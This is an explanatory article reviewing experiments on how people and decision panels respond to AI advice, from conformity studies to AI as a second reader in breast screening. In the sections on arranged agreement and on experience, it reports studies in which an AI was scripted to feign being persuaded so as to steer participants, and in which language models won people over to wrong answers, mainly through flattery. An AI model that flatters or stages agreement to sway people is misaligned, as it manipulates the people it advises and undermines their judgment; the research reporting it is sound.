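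Their results support part of this advice. A dissenting AI made people follow the majority less, but it did not significantly improve their chance of keeping a correct answer on any task when the majority was wrong. On the recidivism task, participants who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right in 67% of cases when the five AIs were unanimous and 37% when one dissented. The second opinions on film reviews also made people resist both good and bad advice. A dissenting AI is most useful if it gives a reason that the reviewer can check.

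### Calculation or social pressure

People who follow three AIs because they think the AIs are probably right show informational conformity. Normative conformity means going along with a group to fit in, which seems an odd way to respond to software.

One participant wrote of feeling obliged to go along when the AIs formed a majority, and another described counting the AIs' answers as votes. But on average, people advised by three or five AIs rated the pressure they felt at between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AIs more intelligent, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations in the first part of the study were significant. About one would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence of either kind of conformity.

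In the second part, 88 new participants received advice from the same sort of trees, but each AI had a human face, a name and a conversational style. These additions had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. People on the dating task found the advice more useful for completing the task with less effort, and people on the income task felt more strongly that the decision was their own. One participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

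*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) directly compared an AI with a human majority by adapting Asch's experiment to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The 165 participants included a control group who answered without outside influence. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the other participants heard an answer that most people in their culture would reject.

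One group heard it from six actors on a video call and had to answer aloud after most of them. The other two groups heard it from what they believed was an autonomous AI, but a hidden researcher was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. The AI gave one of these groups only its answer and gave the other a sentence or two of justification as well, such as that an option would save more lives.

The researchers measured how far people's answers were from those that full conformity would predict, so a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. Giving reasons therefore made the AI much more influential. The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was not significant, but the groups were small. Within the margin of error, the human majority's influence could have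 been stronger by as much as 0.4, nearly the whole difference between it and the AI without reasons. The actors gave no reasons, and might have had more influence if they had.

People seem to have followed the human actors and the AI for different reasons. Participants answered each dilemma aloud and on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons. Many people evidently went along with the actors in public without being convinced. One participant explained the lack of pressure from the AI by asking, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

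A secret ballot lets panel members escape social pressure from colleagues, but it does little if an AI's argument has changed their minds. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the people who followed the AI were mistaken.

### Agreement that someone has arranged

Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because AIs are easy to copy, someone could create an "artificial majority" to steer people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested a small version of this with 480 people in Japan. An AI tried to persuade each participant to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as another listener and began by raising doubts.

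For two groups, the researchers instructed Yuu to accept the argument in the third of five rounds. Participants in these groups changed their attitudes more than those for whom Yuu stayed unconvinced. The change was largest among participants who had a friendly chat with Yuu first.

GPT-4.1 wrote both AIs' messages, and Yuu was instructed to change its position, so the change was not evidence that the argument was good. Advice on healthy eating is fairly harmless, but the same method would also work for harmful advice. A panel that consults several AIs therefore needs to know whether they reached their answers independently.

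### How sure the advice sounds

A single AI can also appear more reliable than it is because of how it words its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between the two. If a model's internal confidence that its answers are right averages 60% and people's confidence averages 80%, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's internal confidence separates them.

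According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, people generally overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The method works only if the model's internal confidence is informative. If a model is confident and wrong, reporting its confidence accurately will mislead people more.

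Other experiments find that people respond to how certain an AI is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Their confidence did not vary significantly with whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or neither.

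*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) studied people who wrote plans with or without a language model's help. A quarter of the plans people submitted after seeing the model's advice were more than 80% similar to that advice. People who relied on it more reported larger increases in confidence, both in the AI and in themselves. A confident reviewer on a mixed panel may therefore have done little more than adopt the AI's answer, and colleagues who defer to that confidence would give the AI extra weight without realising it.

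Consistency is another misleading cue. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that people were largely sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, but less so to whether they were correct. The participants who followed three matching decision trees made a similar mistake.

### Whether experience corrects it

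In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to trust an AI as they work with it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In different conditions, a language model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

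When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. That difference was not reliable, so people could not tell which adviser they had, rather than preferring the bad one. The questions were hard, and people in a pilot answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

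Conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Since the human or AI label made no significant difference in the film-review experiment, the language models' advantage may come more from how they argue than from a general preference for machines. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

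The trivia players described earlier learned which AIs to trust, but they were experts and soon found out whether their answers were right. Many panels do not get such prompt feedback. A committee that rejects a grant application may never learn what the project would have achieved, and a board that keeps someone in prison cannot observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. Unless members of these panels occasionally review cases with known answers, they have little chance to discover that a persuasive AI is often wrong.

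### How often models guess

A well-designed AI could help by declining to answer questions it can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered.

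The rate varies widely between leading models. In early November 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Google's models has fallen even more. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put Gemini 3 Pro at 88%, but Artificial Analysis has since removed some easy questions from the test, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

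The most accurate model is not necessarily the safest to follow. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the November list, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

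Excluding partial answers, Fable's answers were right about 76% of the time and Carbon's about 93%, but Carbon declined to answer many more questions. Carbon may still be more useful to a panel with capable human members, because they can concentrate on the questions it declines and have better reason to trust the answers it gives. An AI that must choose yes or no on every case loses this advantage. If three such AIs know nothing about a case and guess independently, they will still all agree a quarter of the time.

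## AI as a speaking member of a committee

Most of the AIs described so far supplied an answer and took no further part in the decision. Committee members also question one another, defend their views and vote. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) let an AI do all of these things to see how people would treat it.

### An AI with an equal vote

Twenty English teachers in China took part in pairs, and each pair formed a committee with an AI called AESER. Each committee ranked three essays about patience by American seventh-graders, as the judges of a school competition might. Each member first ranked the essays alone, then presented that ranking to the others. After up to 15 minutes of discussion, all three voted, and the majority decided each place in the ranking.

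A neural network trained on about a thousand marked essays produced AESER's scores, which agreed closely with human markers' scores. Speech software could not yet follow a live discussion well enough, so a hidden researcher controlled what AESER's synthetic voice said. The researcher had to choose from templates, which a program filled with scores and the essay sentences that had most affected them. When the teachers fell silent for about five seconds, the researcher could make AESER ask one of them to justify a score that differed from its own. AESER could change its ranking only if it had low confidence about two essays and both teachers approved the change.

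Nine of the ten committees ended with AESER's original ranking, and seven of the 11 teachers who had first ranked the essays differently switched to it. The voting rule explains much of this apparent deference. In eight committees, at least one teacher had independently arrived at AESER's ranking, so it had a majority before anyone spoke. Only one committee adopted AESER's ranking after both teachers had initially disagreed with it. In the remaining committee, both teachers disagreed, AESER gave way, and the vote was unanimous.

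Teachers who changed their minds often credited their colleague's arguments rather than AESER's. But agreement between the colleague and the AI also mattered. One teacher still disagreed after hearing her colleague's case, but began to doubt herself when she saw that the AI had produced the same ranking. Half of the teachers said that AESER's training on many essays made it more credible, which points to informational conformity. No committee worked without an AI, so some of these teachers might have adopted their colleague's view anyway. The essays also had no agreed correct ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether these changes of mind improved the result.

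All but one of the teachers thought AESER contributed something useful. Twelve said its questions had made them reflect on their own judgments, and some liked having a member that did not defer to senior colleagues. They were less happy with it as a discussion partner. It cited the same sentences repeatedly, raised points unrelated to the current topic and could not respond to an argument. When two teachers who disagreed about whether an essay was off topic asked for AESER's view, they got a list of key sentences. These quotations also made some teachers wrongly think that it assessed each sentence separately, when the network was designed to take the whole essay into account.

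A current language model could avoid most of these conversational failures, but that would not settle whether an AI should vote. Eight of the 20 teachers supported an equal vote and five strongly opposed it. One opponent worried that people in awe of the AI's data would already follow it, so adding a vote to that influence would give it more power than a human member. COMPAS had both kinds of influence in the chatroom.

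Another option is to let the committee withdraw the AI's power if it performs badly. In one part of the trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues, AI teammates could answer for the whole team without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have without it, although 73% of the mutings came later than ideal. Muting would be harder to use well on an essay committee, which never learns whether its AI was right.

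### Facts that only one member holds

One reason to use a committee is that its members know different things. Psychologists use the hidden-profile task to study how well groups combine such knowledge. Each member receives only some of the facts, and the best option becomes clear only when the group puts them together. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which teams chose an airline pilot from four candidates with ten attributes each. The best candidate, Gamma, had the most good attributes.

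| Candidate | What one member saw | What the team knew in total |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Each of the other three | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Every member received the same four facts about each candidate, plus two that no other member had. The shared facts made Gamma look worst. Groups often fail at this task because they spend too much time on facts everyone knows, or simply negotiate between their initial preferences.

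The experiment involved 215 students in 81 teams, who talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. Some teams had an AI member called Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that answered typed questions. Alex had all the facts in one version of the experiment, while in the other it replaced a human member and had only that member's facts. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not reveal how much information it had.

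| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| People in each team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

When Alex had all the facts, it recommended Gamma, and teams accepted its recommendation 79% of the time. A team could have been right every time by asking Alex for its answer and following it, so the large gain in accuracy doesn't show that an AI member makes people better at pooling what they know.

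The version with partial knowledge is closer to an ordinary committee, where no member knows everything. Alex helped these teams bring out more of the unshared facts (58%, compared with 39% in teams without an AI). But they also mentioned many more of the shared facts, so the balance between the two was no better. Their accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Alex also introduced new imbalances. Teams discussed the facts that only Alex held more than those that only one person held. They also questioned its answers more often and trusted it less (3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.47) than teams whose Alex knew everything. Most still chose a candidate whom at least one of them had favoured at the start. All eight teams that chose Gamma included someone who had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

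Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted Alex because nobody could confirm the facts that it alone held. When it had all the facts, someone on the team could vouch for each one. This is plausible, but the partly informed Alex also recommended a wrong candidate, so the teams had good reason to doubt it. They followed this recommendation 41% of the time. The others were right to reject it, but most of them did not use the accurate facts that came with it. Even when Alex listed all its facts, only 23% of teams chose Gamma. A committee might do better to ask an AI member for its facts before its recommendation, though the experiment did not test this.

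An AI can also help committee members pool what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to facilitate groups of three that were choosing between candidates for a faculty post. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no vote and no information about the candidates beyond what people wrote in the chat. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the 92 groups with a facilitator, compared with 32.6% of the 46 groups without one.

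The facilitator worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, but only the public version significantly increased the number of unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate, from an average of 1.7 to 2.3 out of six. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate, part of the improvement may have come from persuading one dissenter in groups where the other two members were already correct.

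An earlier and larger experiment found no such improvement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) studied 281 groups that chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator led them to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final decision. The two results may both be right, since GPT-5 is a stronger model and the tasks differed. The teams with a partly informed Alex, like the groups with GPT-4o, shared more facts without making better decisions.

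### When a member can prove the answer

The COMPAS experiment found that groups relied on an AI more than individuals did. Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite with logic puzzles in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Forty-six master's students worked through 19 multiple-choice puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot, which was right on 13. Twenty-two students worked alone and the others worked in groups of four. Everyone first answered privately. Some groups then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice first.

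Individuals' final answers were right on 69.1% of the puzzles, about the same as the AI's 68.4%. Groups that discussed first reached 75.0% and groups that saw the advice first reached 78.9%, but neither was significantly better than the AI. Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer because of wrong advice.

Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers helps more than AI does, but their error counts suggest otherwise. In the groups that discussed first, combining the members' private answers would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and consulting the AI reduced them to 19. The AI stage included another minute of discussion, so the AI's advice may not account for all of the larger drop.

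The puzzle study's result differs from the COMPAS result partly because the two studies measured different things. The puzzle study counted only cases in which people started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one, while the COMPAS measure also included mistakes that people would have made without the AI. A group's right starting answer usually has the support of several members, which makes it harder to overturn than one person's.

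The difference between the tasks probably matters more. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but no one can do that with a prediction about reoffending. Discussion is therefore more likely to expose a wrong AI answer in a puzzle. The puzzle study is weak evidence by itself because it had only six groups according to its text, or seven according to its error counts.

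The order of discussion and advice may also matter. Groups that discussed the puzzle first relied less on the AI, and Natali and colleagues suspect that these groups had become attached to a shared answer. But they also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the other groups had two. If attachment is the cause, members who record their views before seeing the AI's answer should do so separately.

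### Changing the share of AI members

Each of these committees had a single AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of AIs in groups of 24. The players all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and had to develop a common way of describing it. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired them at random and each wrote a one-sentence description. The partners then saw each other's sentences and a similarity score, which determined their pay.

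The human players were students from Chinese universities. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were. The AIs were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can also process images.

A program measured agreement by turning each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. Identical sentences score 1. The group's level of agreement is the average score across all 276 possible pairs of players in the last round. The table also shows how many of the 40 rounds a person would spend, on average, with an AI partner.

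| AIs among the 24 players | Agreement in the last round | Compared with no AIs | Rounds with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.695 | | 0 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8.0% | 5 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1% | 14 |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −14.5% | 21 |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3% | 31 |

The groups with three and 18 AIs reached similar levels of agreement but described the figure very differently. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" with three AIs, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how far the final descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three AIs and 0.05 with 18.

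### Why the AIs' wording spread

The AIs had an advantage from the first round because they were copies of one model and began with similar descriptions, while people began with many different ones. In the first 20 rounds, people also adopted more of their partners' wording than the AIs did. A person who met several AIs therefore kept seeing much the same description, but human partners' wording varied from person to person and changed over time.

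With three AIs, people mostly met other people. The AIs appeared to move towards the human descriptions more than people moved towards theirs, although three AIs are too few for a significant result. With eight or 12 AIs, people moved towards the AIs' wording more than the reverse, but they also met many human partners, and neither style prevailed. With 18 AIs, most partners used the AIs' style, and people adopted it.

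It took fewer AIs to influence the group's vocabulary than its ideas. Chen and colleagues traced where the final words and concepts came from, using a score on which 50% means that AIs and people contributed equally per head. With eight AIs, the AIs' score was 61% for words but only about 36% for concepts. With 18 AIs, it was 100% for concepts, meaning that none of the concepts that lasted had come from people.

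To test the explanation, the researchers changed the AIs' behaviour in further sessions with eight AIs. When they instructed the AIs to keep their own wording, agreement fell by another 9.6% and the AIs' influence on concepts grew. Instructing the AIs to imitate their partners reduced this influence but did not significantly change agreement. Using a smaller, weaker version of the model raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model's less consistent wording, which gave people less to converge on. Making a third of the members AIs therefore does not by itself prevent agreement.

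The experiment's measure of agreement also exaggerates the recovery at 75%. With 18 AIs, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two AIs, which wrote similar sentences from the start, so average agreement would be fairly high even if no person had adopted the AIs' style. With eight or 12 AIs, about half of the pairs combine a person and an AI, so any difference between their styles lowers the average most.

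However, people changed their wording. The group with 18 AIs and six people had an average rating of 0.05. The people wrote a quarter of the descriptions, so if they had kept comparing the figure to real things as much as the group with three AIs did, the average would have been at least 0.20, even if every AI had scored zero.

In a questionnaire after the game, people in the group with 18 AIs agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. In the groups with three to 12 AIs, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, which resembles algorithm aversion. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18, but that group had only six people. Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as pressure to conform. Money is a simpler explanation, because players earned more by matching their partners and most partners were AIs.

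The exact percentages are a poor guide for composing a panel, because the 127 human participants were only enough for one session under each set of conditions. Chance pairings in the early rounds can affect which description spreads, so a second group with eight AIs might have agreed much more or much less. The statistical tests cannot rule this out, because members of a group influence one another and so do not provide independent evidence. Every session included humans, whereas some mock juries consist entirely of AIs.

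The task has no right answer, since "a sitting rabbit" is no more correct a description than "a set of triangles". The experiment therefore measures the AIs' influence, but not whether following them made anyone less accurate. It also paid people to agree, whereas a good juror or peer reviewer should sometimes hold out against the rest.

Panels have to choose words before they can decide anything, and an AI's wording can spread among people who are no longer talking to it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which used either an empathic or a formal style. The AI's language carried over into a later face-to-face interview with another person. In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. The assistant affected the teams' shared language and what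 they paid attention to, even when people reported little trust in it. Taking away an AI member's vote would not remove this kind of influence.

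## Breast screening panels that settle disputes between a radiologist and an AI

Most of the panel members described so far were students or online workers, and nobody's health or liberty depended on their answers. Breast screening panels consist of specialists. Their mistakes are often discovered, because a tumour that a panel dismisses may later cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. Researchers can therefore show a panel old mammograms (X-rays of the breast) along with an AI's assessments of them, and compare the panel's decisions with what later happened to the women.

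The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. In double reading, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The readers may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, and the second can often see the first one's opinion. If they disagree, the case goes to screening arbitration, where one or more readers make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers favour recall. Cases that both readers call normal do not go to arbitration, so arbitrators can only uphold or overturn a recall that at least one reader has recommended.

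Double reading needs twice the labour of single reading, and the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. If an AI replaced the second reader, it would be a member of the panel. In a dispute it would also be an adviser, because the arbitrators would see its opinion and could reject it.

### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement on old cases from two London centres. They began with 50,000 women, most screened in 2016. Google's AI could not process some mammograms, such as those showing breast implants, which left 45,602 women.

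Each woman's case went through two versions of the process. The human arm used the decisions of her two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. The researchers then applied each centre's rules to find the cases that needed arbitration. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every recall.

Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, made fresh decisions in all 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Each pair first looked at the woman's mammogram and her previous one, if she had one. They then saw the first reader's notes, along with either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The boxes carried no score for how suspicious each area was. The readers had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used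 AI before. They were trained in the AI with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with answers.

| After arbitration | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The AI arm was non-inferior on sensitivity and specificity, meaning the researchers could rule out that it was worse by more than five percentage points, a margin they had set in advance. That margin is generous for specificity, because a five-point fall would more than double the number of false recalls, but the AI arm came nowhere near such a fall.

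Sensitivity was only about 50% because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which covers the three years until the next screening and a few months' delay. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 had screen-detected cancers, which the original screening found. Another 136 had interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, usually because of symptoms, and 235 had next-round cancers, which were found at the following screening. A panel that recalled every woman with a screen-detected cancer and nobody else would therefore have a sensitivity of 48.7%. The long follow-up lets researchers check whether the AI would have found some of the other 371 cancers earlier.

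### The cancers that surfaced later

The next table shows the share of women whom at least one reader flagged for recall before arbitration, and the share recalled after it.

| Outcome (number of women) | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
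| Next-round cancer (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 women whose cancer was found later, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21, so the difference fell from 73 women to ten. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the AI did not lead to earlier detection.

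The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The paper compares the 93 with all 8,732 arbitrations. This makes such mistakes look very rare, because the total includes arbitrations from the human arm and more than nine in ten of the arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

The AI's recalls are a better basis for comparison. It recalled about 105 women whose cancer was found later, and the pairs overruled it on 80 of them (76%). For cancers detected at screening, the pairs overruled only about 4% of its recalls.

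Some of the 93 recalls were right by accident. Specialists outside the study had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of these women. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 cases, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another.

The AI will inevitably mark healthy tissue in a few women who have cancer. It marked something on 7% of the mammograms of women who stayed free of cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if it could not detect cancer. A pair that rejected a box around healthy tissue judged the box correctly, even though the woman had cancer. That leaves 48 women whose cancer the AI had marked and whose recall the pair still cancelled.

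### Why the pairs rejected correct recalls

Distrust of the AI is an obvious possible explanation for the rejected recalls. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and only one chose either of the top two. Readers were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. That comparison is weak evidence of distrust, because people who have just rejected a recall will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it.

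The human arm provides a better test. Arbitration there cancelled 59% of the flags on later cancers and 60% of those on women without cancer, compared with 75% and 73% in the AI arm. The pairs may have cancelled a larger share in the AI arm because they distrusted the AI or because its flags were less convincing. The comparison cannot isolate distrust, because the pairs always knew when an opinion came from the AI. In both arms, they were about as likely to cancel a flag on a later cancer as a false alarm, so they seem to have been unable to tell the two apart.

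Often there may have been nothing for a person to see. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) examined interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme, and radiologists who reviewed the earlier mammograms found no abnormality in 68.9% of cases. In the British study, specialists recorded the position of later cancers by marking where the tumour would have been on the earlier image, so a well-placed AI box does not prove that a person could have seen anything there.

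The Swiss study also shows that a recall does not guarantee a diagnosis. After the original screening, the programme had investigated 13.5% of the women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers, and had found no cancer. Warren and colleagues count every recalled woman with cancer as a success, so their figures may overstate how many diagnoses were lost when the pairs cancelled a recall.

Earlier images also played a part. A previous mammogram was available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. A suspicious area that looks the same as it did three years ago is more likely to be harmless, but a slow-growing tumour can also look unchanged. The readers knew that the AI did not analyse earlier images. Of the 21 who answered the survey, 12 said the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications (small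 deposits of calcium).

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same AI, found evidence that earlier images help human readers. At women's first screenings, where no earlier image exists, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader recalled 11.8%, though the AI flagged at least as many cancers. At later screenings, the AI recalled more women than the readers did. Arbitrators who gave weight to an earlier image were therefore using information that the AI lacked. But this can explain only some of the 93 errors, because arbitrators who had an earlier image said it had changed their decision only slightly more often in the overruled cancers (65.7%) than in all arbitrations with an earlier image (60.0%).

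Misplaced boxes may have distracted the pairs or damaged the AI's credibility. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 such boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Part of this difference is automatic, because 36 of the overruled cases had only misplaced boxes. But the boxes carried no scores, so a pair could not tell whether the AI's confidence was much higher for one than for another. Warren and colleagues suggest adding confidence values and the suspected type of abnormality.

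Stray marks can't explain the 24 cases in which the AI had marked only the cancer. The lack of a visible sign fits the overall pattern best, since it explains why the pairs succeeded with screen-detected cancers and failed with later ones in both arms. If that is the main cause, persuading arbitrators to trust the AI more would also make them accept more of its false alarms.

### What the overruling gained

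The AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the panels overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). Counting only the AI's recalls, the panels' over-reliance (accepting a wrong recall) was 26%, and their under-reliance (rejecting a correct one) was about 21%. Under-reliance was low almost entirely because of screen-detected cancers, which the original readers had also found.

If the pairs had accepted every recall the AI made, sensitivity would have risen from 49% to about 62%, and specificity would have fallen from 96.8% to about 92%. The centres would have recalled 2,400 more women, raising the recall rate from 3.9% to 9.2%. Of these additional women, 93 would have had cancer, or about one in 26, compared with one in five of the women actually recalled in the AI arm. A recall brings anxiety and sometimes a biopsy, so the pairs' caution spared many women harm.

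The AI arm did better than the human arm at centre 1, probably as much because of extra human review in arbitration as because of the AI's judgment. Specificity was 0.7 points higher and the recall rate 0.6 points lower, both significant differences, while centre 2 showed no difference in either. When two human readers at centre 1 agreed on a recall, the woman went straight to further tests. The AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a second human reader did, so more of the first reader's recalls went to arbitration, where two people could cancel them. Centre 2 already sent every recall to arbitration, so it had less to gain.

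### Fewer readings, more disputes

Replacing the second reader with the AI halved the number of ordinary readings for women whose mammograms the AI could process. The reduction across all women was 46%, because the others still needed two human readers. Arbitrations rose at both centres, but by very different amounts.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | Disagreements only | All recalls |
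| Arbitrations in the human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations in the AI arm | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |

The AI caused more disputes partly because it flagged more healthy women than a human reader would. It also judged without seeing the first reader's opinion, which the second readers at both centres could see. They may sometimes have agreed with the first reader because they followed that opinion, which would have reduced disputes. The increase was smaller at centre 2 because it already sent every case flagged by at least one reader to arbitration.

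Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would reduce total reading time by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Their published counts imply smaller reductions. At centre 1, the human arm needed 46,038 readings and 891 arbitrations, equivalent to 50,493 readings. The AI arm needed the equivalent of 33,809, or 33% fewer. The same calculation gives a reduction of 34% for centre 2, and about 31% for both centres together if women whose images the AI could not process are included.

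Kelly and colleagues reached a similar figure with a larger group of 115,973 women from five screening services. They calculated that using the AI as second reader would cut reading time by 32% but increase arbitrations by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. In services that let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, the AI would save time for a wider group of staff but add work for the few who can arbitrate.

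The number of disputes also depends on the AI's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it recommends a recall. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022) simulated this with Norwegian records. Two human readers had sent 8.8% of cases to a consensus panel. Replacing one of them with an AI set to flag as many cases as an average radiologist would have raised that share to 10.4%, and another setting would have raised it to 14.2%.

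A threshold that works on old images may not work on new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on 9,266 new cases in London without showing its results to the readers. They had chosen its threshold using images from about eight years earlier. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Newer X-ray machines and changes in the readers' habits probably contributed to the difference. The researchers raised the threshold, which reduced the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been a member of the panels, the original threshold would have caused a very large number of disputes.

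### Why older simulations could not show this behaviour

Before Warren and colleagues' study, researchers usually estimated the effect of an AI reader by reusing old arbitration decisions. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) did this for an AI called Mia in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, using 275,900 cases from Britain and Hungary. When Mia and the first reader agreed, their answer was final. When they disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion.

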